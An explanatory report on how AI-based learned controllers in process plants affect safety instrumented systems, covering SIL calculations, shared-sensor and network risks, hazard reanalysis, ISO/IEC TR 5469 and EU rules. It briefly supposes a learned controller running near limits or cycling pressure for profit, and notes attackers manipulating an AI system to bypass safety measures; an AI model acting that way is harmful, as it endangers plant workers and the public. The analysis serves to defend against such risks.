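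*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that both standards start from a hazard analysis. People who know the plant's design, operation and maintenance meet to work out what could go wrong, how often and with what consequences. They count failures of the ordinary control system among the causes. If the risk is higher than the owner or the authorities accept, the team assigns part of the required reduction to the SIS.

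The size of the reduction determines a safety integrity level (SIL) for each function. For functions that the plant needs less than once a year, the levels are:

| Level | PFD | Failures the level allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Up to 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Up to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Up to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Up to 1 in 10,000 |

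A higher level also brings stricter rules for the hardware, the software, and the engineers' tools and procedures. Lundteigen explains that these rules exist because a PFD calculation leaves out some kinds of failure and depends on uncertain data. Programming errors, for example, don't appear at a steady rate that could be put into the formula.

The SIS is normally separate from the ordinary control system. According to The 61508 Association (2017), this separation is meant to reduce design errors and failures that affect both systems at once. The rules on nlfnorm.cz require the protective system's sensors to be independent of process control, although the two systems may exchange operating information. HSE recommends further precautions against shared failures, including physical separation, independent power and other utilities, and a different technology such as a mechanical relief valve.

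Safety and control systems can now come as integrated products, so separating them is no longer as simple as using two unconnected cabinets. Lundteigen describes a certified ABB safety controller that belongs to the same product family as ABB's ordinary control system. The 61508 Association wrote its guidance for buyers of such products, who need to know enough to check that the products still provide the separation the standard requires.

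### How a learned controller changes the calculation

A demand is an occasion when the process reaches the trip point and needs the SIS to act. Lundteigen multiplies its frequency by the chance that the function fails:

rate of hazardous events = demand rate × PFD

Suppose the vessel's owner will accept one unprotected overpressure in 1,000 years. Under the old PID controller, engineers expect one demand in ten years. With a PFD of 0.01, the expected rate of unprotected overpressure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, which just meets the target. A PFD of 0.01 is the lowest in the SIL 1 range.

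A learned controller then takes over and runs the process at 11.5 bar because that pressure yields more product. This leaves less margin for disturbances, and demands on the SIS now come once every two years. The rate of unprotected events rises to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years, although the SIS is as reliable as before.

To restore the target, the PFD has to fall to 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 range. Testing every ten weeks instead of every year would bring the calculated PFD down to that level. But, as Lundteigen points out, more frequent testing compensates for unreliable equipment without improving it, and it doesn't satisfy SIL 2's other requirements. The owner may have to replace parts of the SIS, though it could be cheaper to limit the controller to 10.5 bar and give up some product.

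When a control system fails, it should not place more demands on the protective system than the protective system's designers anticipated, even if the control system has no safety role. This general rule comes from Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a post on an engineers' forum. The forum is a weak source, but the rule follows directly from the multiplication.

An owner will find it hard to show that a learned controller obeys the rule. If demands on the shutdown system occur at random, four years without one show with 95% confidence only that the rate is no more than 0.75 a year. Showing that it is no more than one in ten years would take 30 years without a demand. Pressure passes 12 or 13 bar more often, so counting those events gives an earlier warning. None of the published accounts of learned controllers in working plants compares the number of demands before and after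 the change. The number could also fall if the learned controller holds the process steadier than its predecessor did.

### Above one demand a year

The simple multiplication works only when demands are rare compared with tests. If a demand exposes any hidden fault that it meets, and technicians then repair it, the rate of hazardous events is

λ·[1 − (1 − e^(−D·T))/(D·T)]

where D is the demand rate. For the vessel, with λ at 0.02 a year and a yearly test, the two methods compare as follows:

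| Demands | Simple multiplication | Fuller formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in ten years | One event in 1,000 years | One in 1,034 years |
| One in two years | One in 200 | One in 235 |
| One a year | One in 100 | One in 136 |
| Ten a year | One in 10 | One in 56 |

In the last row, the simple multiplication gives an event every ten years, which is too often because the function develops a fault only once in 50 years. Demands are so frequent that one usually arrives before the next test can find the fault. Testing therefore prevents few events, and they occur almost as often as the faults.

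The standards therefore switch from the PFD to the rate of dangerous failures per hour when demands exceed one a year. The vessel's function fails dangerously about 2.3 times per million hours, which is also SIL 1. To limit events to one in 1,000 years under frequent demands, the function could fail dangerously only about once in 1,000 years. A controller that brought the vessel to 14 bar every month would be using the SIS as part of routine control, and the owner would have to rebuild the SIS for that use or withdraw the controller.

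### One fault that defeats both systems

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD also assumes that the two are independent, which is false if the learned controller and the SIS share a sensor, as the alarm and the shutdown at Buncefield shared a switch. If the shared sensor read 7 bar low, the controller would raise the vessel's true pressure to 17 bar and the SIS would not trip. If this fault occurred once every 100 years, so would an unprotected overpressure, which is ten times the target rate, however reliable the logic and the valve are.

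A shared network creates a similar dependence. CISA warns that attackers could manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to bypass safety measures. The agency prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access into it. An advisory system can work this way, but a closed-loop controller needs a path into the network for its commands. At a minimum, nothing sent over that path should be able to change the SIS.

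Maintenance staff sometimes bypass a safety function, for example to repair a sensor without stopping production. The standards require other protection while the function is out of service. Without it, bypassing the function for 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time, would double the vessel's PFD from 0.01 to 0.02. A learned controller that doesn't receive the bypass signal will keep running as close to the limit as before. The owner could require the plant to return to its conventional controller, at a lower pressure, whenever staff bypass a function.

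### Harm that never reaches a trip point

A safety function responds only to the hazard its designers had in mind. The vessel's SIS does nothing if the gas becomes so cold that the steel turns brittle, unless the hazard analysis identified low temperature as a danger and the designers added a function for it. HSE's *Discipline guidance* says that a British major-hazard site's safety report must directly connect the SIS to the hazard it protects against.

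A controller can also cause slow damage without exceeding any limit. Suppose it swings the pressure between 9 and 13 bar every 15 minutes because doing so is profitable. The vessel goes through about 35,000 cycles a year without reaching the 14 bar limit. If it was designed for 20,000 cycles in its lifetime, the metal could develop fatigue cracks within the first year. An inspection could find the cracks, but only if someone knew to schedule it earlier because of the new controller.

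A pressure trip also doesn't detect bad product. At Fadhili, treated gas could contain too much hydrogen sulfide while every pressure, level and temperature stayed normal. Stopping such gas requires an analyzer that measures its composition and a valve that diverts it. The companies' accounts mention the plant's interlocks but don't describe such a function.

### Why new operating states need a new hazard analysis

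A trip point depends on assumptions about how the plant will be running when a fault occurs. The vessel's shutdown valve takes ten seconds to close. In the operating states the original team examined, a fault could raise the pressure by at most 0.1 bar a second, so a trip at 14 bar would stop the rise by 15 bar, safely below 16.

If a learned controller runs the process with a higher gas flow, the same fault might raise the pressure by 0.3 bar a second. The SIS then trips at 14 bar and the valve closes in ten seconds as designed. Even though nothing in the SIS has failed, the pressure reaches 17 bar. The trip point should now be below 13 bar, and only a new analysis would reveal that.

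Plants already have procedures for deliberate changes. Lundteigen notes that engineers may need to revise the hazard analysis when they change a setpoint in an SIS or fit a sensor with a different range. When an engineer proposes raising the normal pressure from 10 to 11.5 bar, the request prompts someone to check whether the SIS still suits the process. An optimizer can make the same change overnight without a request to trigger that check.

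Repeating the analysis after every retraining would be impractical, and it would be impossible for a controller like BCOOLER, which retrained daily. A better approach is to analyze a range of operation in advance and enforce it with fixed limits outside the model. Retraining within that range then needs no new analysis, but widening the range does. The Chinese server halls and the Fadhili gas plant both extended their controllers' scope in stages, and at a plant with hazardous materials each extension would be a reason to recheck the analysis.

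A controller with 12 settings, such as BCOOLER, has 4,096 possible combinations even if each setting takes only its highest or lowest value, which is too many for a team to discuss in a workshop. Engineers could use a simulator to search for the combinations that make the pressure rise fastest and bring those to the team, though a simulator may be inaccurate at such extremes.

### Can a learned model perform the safety function?

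Sources disagree on how firmly IEC 61508 excludes AI. Lundteigen writes that the current edition, from 2010, does not permit it. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard's software part lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. "Not recommended" means that a designer who uses the technique anyway has to justify it, so the entry is not a complete ban. It also concerns AI that corrects faults in software, not every use of a neural network.

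In practice the two descriptions lead to nearly the same result, because a learned model has trouble meeting the standard's other requirements. Lundteigen picks out four properties that the standard expects of safety software:

| Expected property | The difficulty with a learned model |
| --- | --- |
| A correct specification | The training data imply what the model should do, but nobody has written it down |
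| No built-in design faults | Engineers can't review the model line by line as they would ordinary code |
| Simplicity | People can't easily understand or fully verify how it reaches an answer |
| Predictable behavior | It may respond unexpectedly to conditions missing from its data |

Before the 1980s, safety logic consisted of electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers made similar objections to ordinary software, arguing that it was opaque, hard to verify and too easy to change. The industry eventually accepted software, but with restrictions. For example, ABB's manual for its safety controller forbids loops in one of the programming languages that engineers may use for safety functions. Such restrictions make a program easier to check, but it is harder to see how they would help with a neural network, which is useful because it combines many inputs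 in ways that nobody specified.

Testing alone cannot easily show that a model is reliable enough for a safety function. To show with 95% confidence that its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.01, engineers would need about 300 independent demands without a failure. For a PFD below 0.001, they would need about 3,000. At one demand every ten years, 300 demands would take 3,000 years, so engineers would have to simulate nearly all of them. Conventional safety functions haven't faced 300 real demands either, but an engineer can read a rule such as "close the valve above 14 bar" and check it completely, and then mainly has to estimate the reliability of the hardware.

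For a simple pressure limit, a learned model would add difficulty and no benefit. It could be more useful where no single reading shows the danger, such as when a chemical reaction starts to run away while temperature and pressure are still normal. Designers could then let the model request an early shutdown and keep the fixed trip, which would still act if the model missed the reaction. False alarms from the model would, however, cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

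### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO and IEC published their first guidance on AI and functional safety in January 2024 as a technical report, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report describes methods but does not set requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

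TR 5469 gives an example classification of AI by its relation to the safety function. The last column below applies the levels to the pressure vessel.

| Level | Role of the AI | On the vessel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make its decisions automatically | A network decides when to close the shutdown valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot make its decisions | A model diagnoses a sticking valve |
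| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool helps engineers test the trip logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The learned pressure controller |
| D | Outside it and sufficiently isolated to have no effect | A model on a separate network plans deliveries |

TR 5469's example for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. By that standard, a learned controller concerns safety engineers even if it has no safety role.

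A second scale ranks the technology by how well engineers can verify it. Existing standards are enough for class I, while class II needs additional methods. No adequate methods were known for class III in 2024, so a class III model is unsuitable for any level from A to C, including the pressure controller and the trip. Deep-learning models are more likely to belong to class II or III.

For those levels, the classification also allows learning only during development. A controller that retrained every day and could affect the demand rate would not meet this requirement, because each update moves the model further from the version that engineers tested. Its owner could freeze the model and test each new version before use, or isolate the controller well enough to qualify for level D, though complete isolation is hard to claim when the controller sets the pressure that the SIS monitors.

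TR 5469 recommends designing the system to stay safe when the AI fails, rather than relying only on better AI. Its suggestions include a conventional backup controller and a supervisor that keeps the AI within safe limits, similar to the fallback controllers and filters already in use elsewhere.

Its successor, TS 22440, is planned as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to BSI, the British standards body, it has the same scope as TR 5469, including conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Formal work on the first two parts began in May 2024. The third was a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, and no part is known to have been published by early October. Until TS 22440 is published, TR 5469 remains current, and plant owners have guidance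 on classifying a learned controller but no international standard to certify it against.

### The European rules

The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and make it appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. The supplier can assess its own compliance.

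It is less clear whether a learned controller counts as a safety component. The Act's definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe a controller at a gas plant. But its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure and are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centers. On that narrower reading, a controller that only saves energy is not a safety component even if it makes demands on the SIS more frequent, although TR 5469 would put it in level C.

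The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026, but amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products under EU safety law. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* places critical infrastructure in the earlier group. Chemical plants are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, but a safety device for pressure equipment can fall under the later date as a product.

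A separate law, the Machinery Regulation, applies to machines such as compressors from January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components before sale if their behavior wholly or partly evolves through machine learning. A machine with a self-evolving control system must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

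*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article in Social Europe, says the Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission instead has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. The article objects that manufacturers meanwhile have no equivalent duties on matters such as data governance. The criticism is fair, although the requirement for independent assessment remains. However, the law firm Cobalt still lists machinery among the products that must meet the AI Act's own requirements from August 2, 2028. Social Europe's account is more specific about the legal change and is probably right, but a manufacturer should check the regulation before relying on either.
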